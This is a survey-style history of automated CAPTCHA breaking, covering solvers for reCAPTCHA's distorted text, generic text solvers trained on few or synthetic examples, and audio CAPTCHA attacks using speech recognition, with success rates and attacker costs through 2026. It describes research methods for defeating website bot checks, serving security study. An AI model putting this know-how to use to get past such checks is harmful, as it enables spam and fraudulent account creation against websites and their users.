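Baecher and colleagues used shape contexts to match whole words, as Mori and Malik had, rather than cutting words into letters. They drew 22,282 common English words in the Times typeface, with the letters squeezed together, and looked for the drawing that best fitted the puzzle. To save time, the program identified the first and last letters, which are the easiest to isolate, and then discarded poor matches in rounds, comparing more points each time. For puzzles with an ellipse, they trained a classifier to decide whether each point on an outline belonged to the ellipse or to a letter.

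The group also found a way to measure success without guessing which word counted. People solving puzzles for the group soon learned to recognise the scanned word, and deliberately typed a wrong answer for it. If reCAPTCHA accepted the response, the other word had to be the control word. The group tested its solver only on words confirmed in this way.

| Version | Attack | Puzzles tested | Success rate |
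|---|---|---|---|
| 1: line through the words | Wilkins | 200 | 5–17.5% |
| 2: no line | Wilkins | 40 | about 5% |
| 2: no line | Baecher and colleagues | 496 | 12.7% |
| 3: inverted ellipse | Houck | about 5,000 | about 10% |
| 3: inverted ellipse | Baecher and colleagues | 1,005 | 5.9% |
| 4: no ellipse, regular distortion | Houck | not reported | about 30% |
| 4: no ellipse, regular distortion | Baecher and colleagues | 301 | 11.6% |

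The rows for Baecher's group give the best comparison between versions because the group used the same method throughout. The first redesign added the ellipse and roughly halved their success rate. The second removed it, and the rate returned to about its earlier level. The difference between 12.7 and 11.6 percent is well within sampling error.

These rates also understate what the method could do. When the right word was on the group's list, the solver found it 22 percent of the time on version 2 and 23.5 percent on version 4, which implies that the list lacked about half the words. The solver also worked even though its reference drawings were clean and it had no model of faded ink or scanner noise, the distortions that were supposed to make reCAPTCHA special.

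When Baecher and colleagues presented their attack in June 2011, the operator had already switched to a fifth version of reCAPTCHA, according to their slides. It isn't clear that the attack prompted the change.

The same year, El Ahmad, Yan and Tayara (2011), in *The Robustness of Google CAPTCHAs*, attacked both reCAPTCHA and the separate test that Google had designed itself. Both tests relied on crowding letters together, the defence that Yan and El Ahmad had recommended after breaking Hotmail's test. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *The Robustness of Hollow CAPTCHAs*, call the attack effective on both and list a success rate of 62 percent, which applies only to Google's own test. More importantly, a minor change was enough to adapt the program to a newer version of reCAPTCHA, so changing the puzzles, which the operator could still do overnight, no longer guaranteed that an attacker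 had to start again.

### A network that read the whole picture

In a December 2013 paper, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google settled whether programs could read reCAPTCHA's distorted text. They had built a neural network to read house numbers in Street View photographs, and when they tried it on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text, it read 99.8 percent correctly.

Most earlier solvers found the letters first and then identified them. Goodfellow's network did both jobs together. It computed a single set of features from the whole picture X and passed them to several classifiers, one for the length of the string and one for each position in it. The probability it assigned to a string S of n characters was

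**P(S | X) = P(L = n | X) × P(S₁ = s₁ | X) × … × P(Sₙ = sₙ | X)**

Here L is the length and sᵢ is the character in position i. During training, the researchers gave the network pictures with their correct answers and adjusted all its parts together to make those answers more probable. They did not mark where each character began or ended, so the network had to learn which parts of a picture mattered for each position. To read a new picture, it picked the most probable length and the most probable character for each position.

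Crowded letters, lines and arcs had worked by making programs split a word in the wrong places, but this network read the word without splitting it. It also needed no word list, unlike the solver that Baecher's group built. Its accuracy was far higher than an attacker needed. If errors are independent, reading 99.8 percent of eight-letter strings correctly means misreading about one letter in 4,000.

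reCAPTCHA's distorted text was easier for Google's network than the street numbers it was built to read. Google's announcement, reprinted by RoboticsTomorrow as *New Computer Vision Project Can Solve reCAPTCHAs With Over 99% Accuracy* (2014), gives 90 percent accuracy on difficult street numbers and over 99 percent on reCAPTCHAs. Gizmodo pointed out that a CAPTCHA is small and black and white, without the changes in light and colour that complicate a photograph.

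An outsider would have found this attack harder to mount in 2013. Google ran reCAPTCHA, so it could presumably produce as many labelled puzzles as it wanted, while Baecher's group had to gather theirs by hand. Goodfellow's experiment also used synthetic text, so it didn't directly test the claim about faded print, but by then Google was using synthetic text as its hardest puzzle.

### Four more years in service

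Google announced the result on 16 April 2014. Vinay Shet, reCAPTCHA's product manager, wrote that "relying on distorted text alone isn't enough", according to Tech Monitor. Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) reported that Google now weighed several clues besides the typed answer but didn't name them. Google had already made its puzzles easier for people in 2013 and started judging visitors partly by their behaviour. A reader commenting under Google's *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology just got smarter* (2014) claimed a success rate of about 90 percent and asked whether people weren't supposed to do better than computers.

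A successor that used a checkbox and photographs came out later in 2014, but the text remained on many large websites. Gao, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Generic Attack on Text Captchas*, found it on Google, YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter. The control word had become a string of digits, and the other half was a different image task. A program that reads distorted digits does not help digitize old books, so little of the original argument remained. Their solver solved at least 5 percent of the challenges in every scheme they tried.

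Google deprecated the text version on 2 May 2016 but didn't announce a closing date until 18 October 2017. A website owner, ladkong (2017), posted the email that Google sent to sites still using it. According to the email, a small share of visitors would see a warning from November, and the old puzzles would stop working after 31 March 2018.

The email also suggests why retirement took so long. Google could quickly change the distorted text for every site itself, but each owner had to update their own website to move to the newer service.

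### One long life or several short ones

The first published attack, by Wilkins, dates from December 2009, about two and a half years after launch. It counts as a break at the 0.01 and 1 percent thresholds. Whether it meets the 5 percent threshold is less clear, because Wilkins's low estimate is exactly 5 percent, but Baecher's group had clearly passed that threshold by 2011. Google's own network had passed the 50 percent threshold by the end of 2013.

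It is harder to say when real attackers got through in large numbers. Google saw no sign of this in 2010. A commenter on Schneier's blog reported in October 2011 that at least two sites using reCAPTCHA had been overrun, but the spammers could have been paying people to solve the puzzles. In 2014, Bursztein's group published a generic solver that passed a third of reCAPTCHA's puzzles without any adjustment. Google withdrew the distorted text in 2018.

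December 2013 is the best candidate among these dates for when reCAPTCHA's text stopped working as a test of reading. The earlier attacks succeeded often enough to break it by most standards, but they still failed on most puzzles, and the operator could hope that another redesign would help. Once a program could read 99.8 percent of the hardest text, more distortion would have hurt people more than programs. Google stopped relying on the letters instead of redesigning them again.

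Website owners used reCAPTCHA's text as a single service for almost eleven years, but Baecher and colleagues noted in their survey that a claim to have broken it can refer only to one point in time. The ellipse version appeared around the start of 2010 and was gone within the year, and a fifth version had replaced its successor by June 2011. Counting these versions separately, each lasting months, is a fairer way to date what programs could read, because each redesign disrupted particular solvers without making the puzzles steadily harder. The service lasted as long as it did because its operator could change the pictures quickly and websites were slow to stop using them.

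## Text solvers that work on any scheme, and what they cost to build

Redesigns protected reCAPTCHA's text for years because attackers had built each solver for one set of pictures. Between 2013 and 2024, researchers developed solvers that they could retrain for a new scheme, and one that sometimes worked on a new scheme without retraining. After a redesign, an attacker with such a solver needed computer time and a few hours of labelling rather than a new method.

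### Attacks assembled by hand

*The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) calls the older pattern of attack and redesign an exploit-patch cycle. The slides its authors made for the paper reproduce pages from one such attack, which has separate rules for letters that contain a dot, a loop or a cross. Another rule detects the letter "s". Because its three strokes lie one above another, the program looks for a run of columns more than 25 pixels wide, with at least three dark pixels in each column. A change of type size could have made this rule fail.

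In 2008, after breaking Microsoft's test, Yan and El Ahmad doubted that one segmentation attack could ever work on every text scheme, because there were hundreds of designs. They expected researchers to have a toolbox of methods and combine them afresh for each scheme. According to Gao and colleagues, the Stanford solver of 2011 was still such a toolbox.

### Trying every cut

The 2014 solver finds and reads the letters together, in four steps. First, it traces the upper and lower outlines of the text and marks the points where each outline starts to bend the other way. A line from a point on the top outline to one on the bottom is a possible cut between letters. This produces far more cuts than there are letters, but the method is the same for every scheme.

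Next, the solver collects every piece of the picture between two cuts that is at least 90 percent as wide as the narrowest character in the training examples and at most 110 percent as wide as the widest. It links these pieces into a graph where each left-to-right path is one way of dividing the text. If a shape could be "d" or "cl", the graph contains a path for each.

The third step scores the pieces by comparing each one, pixel by pixel, with labelled examples to find the closest few. Dark pixels count for more, as do those near the centre, because crowded letters share the pixels at their edges. Finally, the solver gives each path a weight based on its scores and adds up the weights of paths that spell the same string, because several different divisions can give the right answer.

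The solver needed only a small addition to handle lines across the text. After failing to remove the lines with a separate program, the researchers added "piece of line" to the list of characters the solver could recognise. That roughly doubled its success rate on Baidu's 2011 scheme, from 8.8 to 17.3 percent, before a round of manual correction. In that round, they looked at pieces the solver had misread between two correctly read neighbours, threw out the bad cuts and added the misread letters to the examples.

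The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the text, and an early version could take nine hours to solve a 12-letter puzzle. Discarding unlikely cuts reduced the time for a four-letter Baidu puzzle from 246 seconds to 3.9, but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. For long strings, the group also used a shortcut that considered two letters at a time.

### What the solver achieved

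The group trained the solver separately for each scheme, on fewer than 1,000 labelled puzzles, without changing its settings. They tested it on about 1,000 new puzzles per scheme.

| Scheme | Earlier solver | 2014 generic solver |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu 2013 | 51% | 55.22% |
| eBay | 43% | 51.39% |
| CNN | 16% | 51.09% |
| Baidu 2011 | 5% | 38.68% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.29% |
| reCAPTCHA 2011 | 40.4% | 22.67% |
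| reCAPTCHA 2013 | none listed | 22.34% |
| Yahoo | none listed | 5.33% |

The figures for CNN, Wikipedia and Yahoo come from the two-letter shortcuts, because a vote over all paths would have taken too long. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 33.34 percent for reCAPTCHA, but the introduction, results table and conclusion all give about 22 percent for both versions, so the lower figure is the one to use.

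The hand-built attack on reCAPTCHA's 2011 version did much better than that, but the attack's designers acknowledged that it couldn't solve CNN's scheme. The generic solver could solve both, and it kept working after redesigns. Its success rate on Baidu's scheme rose by more than 16 points after Baidu replaced its letters with hollow outlines between 2011 and 2013. When reCAPTCHA introduced stronger distortion, the solver's success rate there fell by 0.3 points, well within sampling error.

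Crowding the letters more tightly wouldn't have saved these schemes either. Bursztein and colleagues generated six-letter puzzles at eight spacings and gave people 2,000 of each. At the overlap that brought the solver close to zero, people solved fewer than 20 percent. Thomas, Punera and colleagues, a group led from Yahoo's research laboratory, had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Framework for Evaluation of Text Captchas* (2013). They also used letter recognition to decide where to cut, and compared their solver with 223 people on 10,000 puzzles they had made themselves. Most distortions hurt the people and the solver about equally. The best exception was leaving gaps in the strokes, which hurt the solver badly while people still did respectably.

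Bursztein's group justified publishing the method partly by saying that it was complex and would cost more to reproduce than hiring people to solve the puzzles. Building it probably did cost more, but it is less clear that running it did. On eBay, the faster version took 2.31 seconds per puzzle on a laptop and solved 48 percent, or about 750 puzzles an hour. At $1 per 1,000, people would have charged about 75 cents for those answers, so a cheap computer could compete. On Yahoo, it got only about 17 correct answers an hour, which people would have sold for less than two cents.

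### Strokes instead of cuts

Yan had doubted in 2008 that a universal attack was possible, but helped Gao and colleagues write a simpler one in 2016. Their solver first applies four filters, which pick out horizontal strokes, vertical strokes and strokes along each diagonal. This breaks crowded, hollow and ordinary letters into small strokes, which the program numbers from left to right. It then has to group neighbouring strokes that belong to the same letter.

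Suppose c(i, j) is the recogniser's confidence that strokes i + 1 to j form one character, and V(j, m) is the highest total confidence for reading the first j strokes as m characters. The program can build up the best reading from shorter ones:

**V(j, m) = max over i < j of [V(i, m − 1) + c(i, j)]**

In one Baidu puzzle with 14 strokes, the best division gave "sdn3", with a total confidence of 3.32 out of 4. The program keeps only the best result at each point, so it doesn't have to follow every path separately. If the length of the text varies, the program tries each possible length.

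For each of ten schemes used by the 20 most popular websites, the group collected 500 puzzles to prepare the solver and another 500 to test it. Success rates ranged from 5 percent on Yahoo to 77.2 percent on reCAPTCHA, which by then showed an easier string of digits. On an ordinary desktop computer, the solver took 3 to 13 seconds per puzzle for nine of the schemes and 29 seconds for Yahoo's. It also solved 7.8 percent of puzzles from an older reCAPTCHA scheme and 2.2 percent of those from the Russian search engine Yandex, which used hollow letters and which no published attack had broken before.

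These rates are modest, and the group accepted that a solver made for one scheme might do better. But for an attacker with many targets, one program that works on every site is more useful than a very accurate one that works on a single site. The group also tried strengthening Amazon's puzzles by overlapping, rotating and warping the letters together. This cut the solver's success rate from 25.8 to 1.4 percent, still above the 1 percent threshold, but the group didn't check whether people could read the altered puzzles.

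They also tried a neural network as the recogniser, and it did worse than the simpler matching method on eight of the ten schemes. Training on 500 puzzles was probably too little, since the network that Google tried on reCAPTCHA in 2013 had trained on millions. Neural networks would be practical for an outsider only if they needed fewer labelled puzzles.

### Learning from a few examples

The company Vicarious tried to do this by building more knowledge into the model. It announced a CAPTCHA solver in 2013 without publishing the method, and critics asked for a peer-reviewed paper, according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*. The paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, appeared in *Science* in October 2017.

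Most image-recognition networks start with few assumptions about objects. Vicarious built its model to separate an object from its background, and an object's outline from its surface, and called these built-in assumptions scaffolding. The model can then treat a crowded picture as several known letter shapes, some partly hidden behind others, so it finds and recognises the letters at the same time. It has no special rules for CAPTCHAs. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* explains that the company chose CAPTCHAs as a test because people can read a new style without practising on it.

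A later comparison lists success rates for the model of 66.6 percent on reCAPTCHA, 57.4 percent on Yahoo and 57.1 percent on PayPal. It learned from only a few examples, while a conventional network needed about 2.3 million labelled images to do well on reCAPTCHA. (The paper's claim of 300-fold data efficiency refers to a different task, reading text in photographs of ordinary scenes.)

In WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), Vicarious co-founder Dileep George said that earlier attacks had exploited weaknesses in particular CAPTCHAs and that slight changes to a CAPTCHA could defeat these attacks. That was a fair description of most attacks before 2013, but not of the generic solvers from Bursztein's and Gao's groups. Vicarious added higher accuracy from very little data. But it had spent years developing the model that reduced the need for labels, and few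 attackers would have had the resources to do the same.

### Training on artificial puzzles

Another way to reduce labelling work is to generate the training puzzles. A program that draws distorted words can label each picture with the word it drew, so it can supply as many labelled pictures as a network needs. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reported that networks trained this way broke several styles of CAPTCHA very accurately. But the networks were brittle when puzzles differed from those the generator produced. Fixing this meant improving the generator, which again took work for each scheme.

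Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, automated much of that work. They began with 500 real, labelled puzzles from the target website and a list of its features, such as background noise, overlapping letters and hollow type. One network, the generator, adjusted artificial puzzles to resemble the real ones, while a second classified puzzles as real or artificial. They stopped training when the second network identified fewer than 5 percent of the artificial puzzles. The generator could then make a million puzzles in less than a minute.

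The group used 20,000 artificial puzzles to train a network to remove backgrounds, fill in hollow letters and widen the gaps between characters. They trained the solver on another 200,000 artificial puzzles, then retrained its later layers on the 500 real ones, which took under five minutes.

That last step raised the solver's success rate from 7 to 78 percent on Wikipedia's puzzles, and from 4.7 to 44 percent on those of the Chinese site Weibo. The artificial puzzles evidently still differed from the real ones in ways that this step had to correct for, even though a network could seldom distinguish the two.

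In tests on 1,000 new puzzles from each of 11 schemes then in use, the finished solvers' success rates ranged from 3 percent on Google's scheme to 92 percent on that of the Chinese site Sohu. Nine of the 11 rates were above 40 percent. The rate for Google's scheme was low because the generator couldn't imitate its typefaces well. The rates for schemes with texts of varying length may be slightly too high, since the solver was designed for a fixed length. A separate network guessed the length correctly for 89 percent of Wikipedia's puzzles, so if the solver's 78 percent success rate on that scheme assumes that the length is known, the practical rate would be nearer 69 percent.

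The gain over earlier generic solvers was still large. On Yahoo's 2014 scheme, Bursztein's group had solved 5.3 percent of puzzles and Gao's group 9.2 percent, while Ye and colleagues reported solving 75.1 percent. Ye's group took most of its older test puzzles from public collections or from programs that imitated the originals, so this comparison is less exact than the one on schemes in current use.

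Designers had few good responses left. When Ye's group combined every defence they had studied, their solver still passed 46.3 percent of the puzzles, and everyone who had labelled puzzles for the study failed an example on their first attempt. Noisy backgrounds were counterproductive. In a test with 20 people, the solver passed 96 percent of puzzles with complex backgrounds and distorted but separate letters, while the people passed 91 percent.

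Guixin Ye, the lead author, said in Lancaster University's *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete* that websites "should be abandoning captchas". The 2018 paper doesn't go that far. *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2020), an extension of that work, reported a countermeasure that greatly reduced the attack's success. But the 2018 paper had already pointed out a weakness in one such defence, which makes small changes to the picture that mislead a network but not a person. The changes have to suit a particular solver, and the attacker can change the solver's structure quickly.

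### A solver for schemes it has not seen

All these solvers still needed examples from each new scheme. Ousat, Schafir and colleagues, mostly at Florida International University, tried to do without them in *The Matter of Captchas* (2024). They first confirmed that ordinary solvers transfer badly to new schemes. One neural network solved 98 percent of puzzles from its training scheme, but its accuracy dropped sharply on others.

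They then tried an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Because it treats every letter as an object, it needs no separate segmentation step and can handle text of any length. They trained it on 10,000 artificial puzzles from one home-made scheme, chosen because it combined the most defences. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card.

The detector solved puzzles from 13 other schemes. The paper reports an overall success rate of 80 percent when the detector was allowed 20 tries per puzzle, and 63 percent when it was allowed five. Four of the 13 schemes seem to come from the same home-made collection as the training puzzles, which would make them more familiar to the detector than the others.

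The retry formula gives a rough success rate for a single try. The detector passed eBay's test within five tries 82 percent of the time, which implies about 29 percent per try. It passed Sohu's within 20 tries only 20 percent of the time, or about 1 percent per try. Ye's group had reached 86.6 percent on eBay's scheme and 92 percent on Sohu's with solvers trained for each. The detector also failed on several schemes that Ye's solvers could pass, including Wikipedia's, whose letters looked too different from those in the detector's training data.

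In the best test of the detector's usefulness to an attacker, Ousat and colleagues ran it offline on about 1,600 puzzles gathered from live websites. It read just under 20 percent correctly on the first try. They had found more than 3,000 websites that still relied on text CAPTCHAs, including banks and government services, and most of these sites probably used schemes that no researcher had attacked individually.

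### What a new scheme costs the attacker

| Solver | Labelled examples from the new scheme | Further work for each scheme | Time per puzzle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursztein and colleagues, 2014 | under 1,000 | retraining and some manual correction | 6.2 s on average, laptop | 5–55% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2016 | 500 | preparing sample characters | 3–29 s, desktop | 5–77% |
| Vicarious, 2017 | a few | – | – | 57–67% |
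| Ye and colleagues, 2018 | 500 | about 2 days of computing | under 0.05 s, graphics card | 3–92% |
| Ousat and colleagues, 2024 | none | none, after 15 minutes of initial training | not reported | just under 20% on live websites' puzzles |

The number of labelled puzzles needed didn't fall steadily. Ye's method took more computing than the two before it, but less expert work. Collecting 500 puzzles took at most two hours, and one person could label them in less than two more. Training the generator took about two days and training the solver another five hours, on a server with four graphics cards. If all four were busy throughout, that is about 212 card-hours. At an assumed price of $1 per card-hour, an attacker would pay about $212, roughly what people charge for 200,000 answers and about a fiftieth of the $10,000 that Motoyama's group had assumed for a solver in 2010.

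After that, each answer cost almost nothing. Ye's solver passed only 3 percent of the puzzles in Google's scheme, but it was fast enough to produce about 27,000 correct answers an hour if the website allowed unlimited tries. A small redesign could still force the attacker to retrain the solver, but retraining took only a few days, whereas every change that made the text harder to read affected all the website's visitors.

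The leading AI models of 2025 and 2026 can probably read distorted text without much difficulty. The evidence is indirect, because recent CAPTCHA studies mostly test newer kinds of puzzle, but much smaller, specialised networks have read such text for years. An attacker can use a general-purpose model that accepts images without labelled examples or further training, but it may cost more to run. The AI agent that cost 2.4 cents per puzzle was 60 times as expensive as CapSolver's text answers were in 2023, although reading a single line of text should take less work than operating a whole web page. An attacker who wants to solve millions of CAPTCHAs from one scheme may therefore still prefer a small solver trained for it.

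## Audio CAPTCHAs

Blind people use screen readers, which speak the text on a page but can't read a picture of distorted letters. Many websites therefore offered a recording as an alternative. Typically, one or more speakers read out letters or digits at irregular intervals over background noise, and the visitor typed what they heard.

Offering two tests lets an attacker choose the easier one. If the best solver for the pictures has success rate p₁ and the best solver for the recordings has success rate p₂, the attacker's success rate is

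**max(p₁, p₂)**

An audio version can therefore weaken a website's protection but never strengthen it. The Stanford group's audio solver passed 45 percent of Yahoo's recordings in 2011, while the group's generic solver passed only 5 percent of Yahoo's text puzzles in 2014.

### Solvers trained on one site's recordings

Tam, Hyde and colleagues, including Luis von Ahn, published the first formal test of audio CAPTCHAs, *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs*, in 2008. They collected 1,000 recordings each from Google, the news site Digg and an older version of reCAPTCHA, and marked by hand where each character was spoken. For each scheme, they trained their solver on 900 recordings and tested it on the other 100.

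The solver assumed that the characters were the loudest parts of the recording. It cut out a fixed-length piece around each peak and classified it as a particular letter, a digit or noise. The group described each piece with three standard speech-recognition methods (MFCC, PLP and RASTA-PLP), which summarise how a sound's energy is spread across pitches. The group also compared three classifiers: AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules; a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes; and nearest-neighbour matching, which copies the label of the most similar example. The support vector machine did best on all three CAPTCHA schemes.

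| Scheme | Answer | Background | Exactly right | At most one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5–8 digits, one speaker | reversed speech | 67% | 92% |
| Digg | 3–6 letters or digits, one speaker | static or a sound like running water | 71% | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA | 8 digits, several speakers | reversed speech | 45% | 58% |

Only reCAPTCHA was known to accept an answer with a mistake, so the fairest success rates for the attacks are 67, 71 and 58 percent. As with text CAPTCHAs, success depended heavily on segmentation, which means locating each character. Digg's noise lacked the energy peaks of speech, so the characters stood out. A voice played backwards is harder to separate from the characters because its peaks are much like those of a spoken digit. People passed reCAPTCHA's audio test only 70 percent of the time, although that figure may refer to the harder version that had replaced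 the one attacked.

In *Decaptcha* (2009), Bursztein and Bethard attacked eBay's audio CAPTCHA, which strung together six digits spoken by different people. They first tried Sphinx, a free general-purpose speech recogniser. It produced an answer for 3.6 percent of the recordings and solved 1 percent. A version tuned to digits did worse, at 0.3 percent.

Bursztein and Bethard trained a program on eBay's audio CAPTCHAs, and it solved 75 percent. Labelling was easy because eBay would repeat the same digits in new voices with different noise, so one label covered many recordings. When trained on just 20 versions of each of 25 puzzles, the program solved 76 percent, though it was tested on only 25 new puzzles. They calculated that an attacker with 10,000 network addresses, each limited to ten puzzles a day, could open about 75,000 accounts a day.

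In 2011, Bursztein and colleagues attacked six schemes with an improved version of an earlier solver. The success rates usually quoted from their paper, such as 49 percent for Microsoft, count only the puzzles that the solver attempted. The success rate on all puzzles is the quoted rate multiplied by the share of puzzles attempted.

| Scheme | Attempted | Right when attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
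| Authorize.net | 100% | 89.2% | 89% |
| eBay | 85.6% | 82.9% | 71% |
| Yahoo | 99.1% | 45.5% | 45% |
| Digg | 100% | 41.0% | 41% |
| Microsoft | 80.6% | 49.0% | 39% |
| reCAPTCHA | 99.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The paper reports that the success rate on eBay rose from 75 to 82 percent, but the first figure covers all puzzles and the second only those attempted. Across all puzzles, the rate fell from 75 to 71 percent. Still, 300 labelled recordings and about 20 minutes of training were enough for even the hardest schemes.

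reCAPTCHA was the exception. Its recordings contained what the group called semantic noise, meaning voices that resembled the answer, and a solver that looked for loud passages couldn't tell these from the real digits. The 1.5 percent amounts to about three correct answers in 200, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4 percent. That isn't enough to show that the scheme failed the group's own 1 percent standard.

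Other kinds of noise gave little protection. On artificial recordings with echoes, crackle and similar regular noise, the solver usually scored above 80 percent even when the noise was louder than the digits. People struggled more. When the group hired workers to label new recordings from Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, three people agreed on only about one recording in ten, and nearly a third of the agreed answers for Microsoft were wrong. The group left out Google's own audio test because it couldn't get reliable answers, and judged the test too hard for people to be useful.

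### Google's changes in 2012

Google changed reCAPTCHA's audio test in May 2012, pre-empting a talk by the hacker group DC949. The group's original attack, described on its project page, *Stiltwalker*, had a 99 percent success rate, partly because Google used a limited number of recordings. The program could look up recordings it had processed before and use a neural network for the rest.

By 30 June, DC949 had adapted the program to a newer version, with twelve digits in three tight clusters, and solved 61 percent. The next day Google went back to the version it had introduced in May, and by 4 July the group was solving 59 percent of those. Google then changed the words. At the end of July, DC949 had no attack on the latest version. Its members had tried 30 of the puzzles by hand and got none right, so they had no correct answers to train a program on.

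This was poor security, because the recordings existed for blind visitors, who couldn't go back to the picture if they failed to make out a recording. In *Revised audio captcha is too difficult for most users*, a post on reCAPTCHA's support forum, Lynch (2012) described a blind tester with generally good hearing who had tried for four hours without passing. Another poster, who was testing reCAPTCHA for a dissertation, had seen one person pass the audio test in 30 trials. These are anecdotes from people with reason to complain, but DC949's own result supports them.

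Making the recordings harder didn't keep programs out for long either. In 2013 another group solved 52 percent of reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles with hidden Markov models, a statistical method then standard in speech recognition.

### From trained solvers to public services

Until then, most attackers had collected recordings from one site, labelled them and trained a recogniser on them. When the operator changed the voices or the noise, they had to repeat much of this work. General speech recognition could avoid that, but in 2009 it solved only 1 percent of eBay's audio CAPTCHAs.

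Speech recognition was already much better by July 2012, when DC949 solved 56 percent of Slashdot's audio puzzles with a "chrome solver", apparently the speech recognition in Google's Chrome browser. In 2016 a researcher sent whole reCAPTCHA recordings to Google's speech recognition and solved some of them, but published no success rate. Google then lengthened its hardest puzzles from four or five digits to ten and added noise, which defeated that attack.

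*unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and Hughey, 2017) showed how to beat the longer puzzles without training a recogniser. The program cut each recording at the silences and sent every digit to six free speech-recognition services. These services were built for ordinary speech, so they often returned a word instead of a digit. The program used a list of sound-alikes to turn "free" into 3 and "mine" into 9, then took a weighted vote of the services' answers.

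After these corrections, Microsoft's Bing was the most accurate of the six services, recognising 67 percent of the digits, but it solved only 10 percent of the puzzles. Bing and IBM's service together solved 47 percent, four services solved 78 percent, and all six solved 80 percent. The services missed the digit 6 most often, so the program guessed 6 whenever none of them recognised a digit. That raised the success rate to 85 percent on 459 puzzles from live websites.

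The program also benefited from reCAPTCHA's tolerance of one wrong digit. With a per-digit accuracy of p = 0.934 and independent errors, its expected success rate is

**p¹⁰ + 10p⁹(1 − p) ≈ 0.505 + 0.357 ≈ 0.86**

If reCAPTCHA had required all ten digits, the program would have passed only about half the time. But reCAPTCHA accepted imperfect answers to help people with a difficult test, and requiring every digit would have made it harder for them.

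The program solved each puzzle in 5.4 seconds on average, while the recordings lasted 19 seconds, and reCAPTCHA accepted answers before a person could have heard all the digits. The program ran on a small rented computer within the services' free allowances. The only substantial manual work was solving about 100 puzzles to build the list of sound-alikes. Passing the audio test was enough to pass reCAPTCHA, so an attacker could ignore its image puzzles. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that Solanki and colleagues also broke several deployed audio schemes with off-the-shelf speech recognition.

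Google switched to spoken phrases, usually of three or four words according to The Daily Swig's *‘Spot the bot’ just got harder*. The change stopped the original program but made the puzzles easier for speech recognition, because services built for ordinary speech could handle a phrase better than an isolated digit. The Maryland team no longer had to cut up the recording, correct sound-alikes or combine several answers. It sent the whole recording to one service and solved about 90 percent of the puzzles. Google let the team publish the code, according to The Register's *Google-whisperers beat reCaptcha voice challenge with 90% success rate* (2019).

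Tam's group recommended phrases in 2008 because people can use context to fill in words they don't catch. By 2017 speech recognisers could do this too, and Bock and colleagues had warned that phrases would not be a lasting defence, though they suggested a larger vocabulary as a short-term fix. In January 2021 the researcher Nikolai Tschacher sent reCAPTCHA's recordings to Google's own speech-to-text service and got the right answer 97 percent of the time (The Hacker News, 2021).

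Attackers no longer had to build their own speech recognisers, because technology companies were improving theirs for dictation and other ordinary uses and letting anyone use them cheaply. A new audio CAPTCHA now had to defeat those products and keep defeating them as they improved.

*Aura-CAPTCHA* cites evaluations in which cloud services solved audio CAPTCHAs with 99 percent accuracy for less than a cent each. A cent each would be $10 per 1,000, while human typists charged $1 per 1,000 for text CAPTCHAs, so a paid service isn't necessarily the cheapest choice. In the same evaluations, the smallest version of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI that anyone can download, solved digit puzzles with 97 percent accuracy. An attacker who runs Whisper pays only for computer time.

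### People and programs in 2026

Operators can't easily drop audio tests. Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues (2023) say in *Attacks as Defenses* that speech recognition has made them ineffective, but note that the web standards body W3C specifically names audio tests as a means of access. Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *When Being Wrong Is Right* that Google's reCAPTCHA and Amazon's AWS WAF still offered them in late 2026.

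*Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, from January 2026, has the most useful recent figures on deployed schemes. It tested five AI models on 30 puzzles from each of seven schemes. Three of the models answer questions about sound directly, and two transcribe speech for a language model to interpret. Three people also tried each puzzle, but the study recorded only the largest number of attempts that any of them needed. Google's first-attempt rate of 23 percent therefore means that all three people passed on their first attempt for 23 percent of the puzzles. If their errors were independent, each person would have passed on the first attempt about 62 percent of the time, the cube root of 0.233.

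| Scheme | Best program | All three people passed first time | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 97% | 23% | 62% |
| Counting a character | 97% | 50% | 79% |
| Spoken arithmetic | 63% | 80% | 93% |
| MTCaptcha | 47% | 80% | 93% |
| Arkose Labs | 47% | 77% | 92% |
| Telephone-quality speech | 30% | 23% | 62% |

All seven schemes are broken at the 1 and 5 percent thresholds. People still did better than the best program on four of them, but the best program did better than people on Google's, the most widely used. With only 30 puzzles per scheme, the smaller differences are uncertain.

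In November 2026, Bao's group tested newer models on nine designs from earlier research, using 100 puzzles of each. The strongest attack on each design solved between 45 and 100 percent of the puzzles. Fifty native English speakers also tried one puzzle of each design. They passed less than 40 percent of the time on five designs, so programs beat people on all five. One of these was the design that Abdullah's group had proposed as a more robust test, which people passed 24 percent of the time. Bao's group had rebuilt the designs, so its versions may have been harder to understand than the originals.

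In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), the best of several systems transcribed only 9 of 131 deliberately difficult audio clips. This shows that recordings can defeat a given set of models, but a CAPTCHA must also be easy for people and hold up against later models.

Two designs from 2026 try to use peculiarities of human hearing. One, from a January study, reduces speech to a few pure tones, which people can understand once they have heard the normal version. All the listeners passed on the first attempt, and none of the programs passed. When the researchers left out the normal version, 97 percent of the puzzles took at least one listener more than three attempts. They did not test a program trained on this kind of speech.

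Bao's group went further and designed tests that reject the physically correct answer. In one, the visitor must count sounds but leave out those too low or too quiet for most people to hear. People passed 90 percent of the time and the best program 17 percent. A program that always gave the same number would pass about 14 percent of the time if the answers, which range from 2 to 8, are equally likely.

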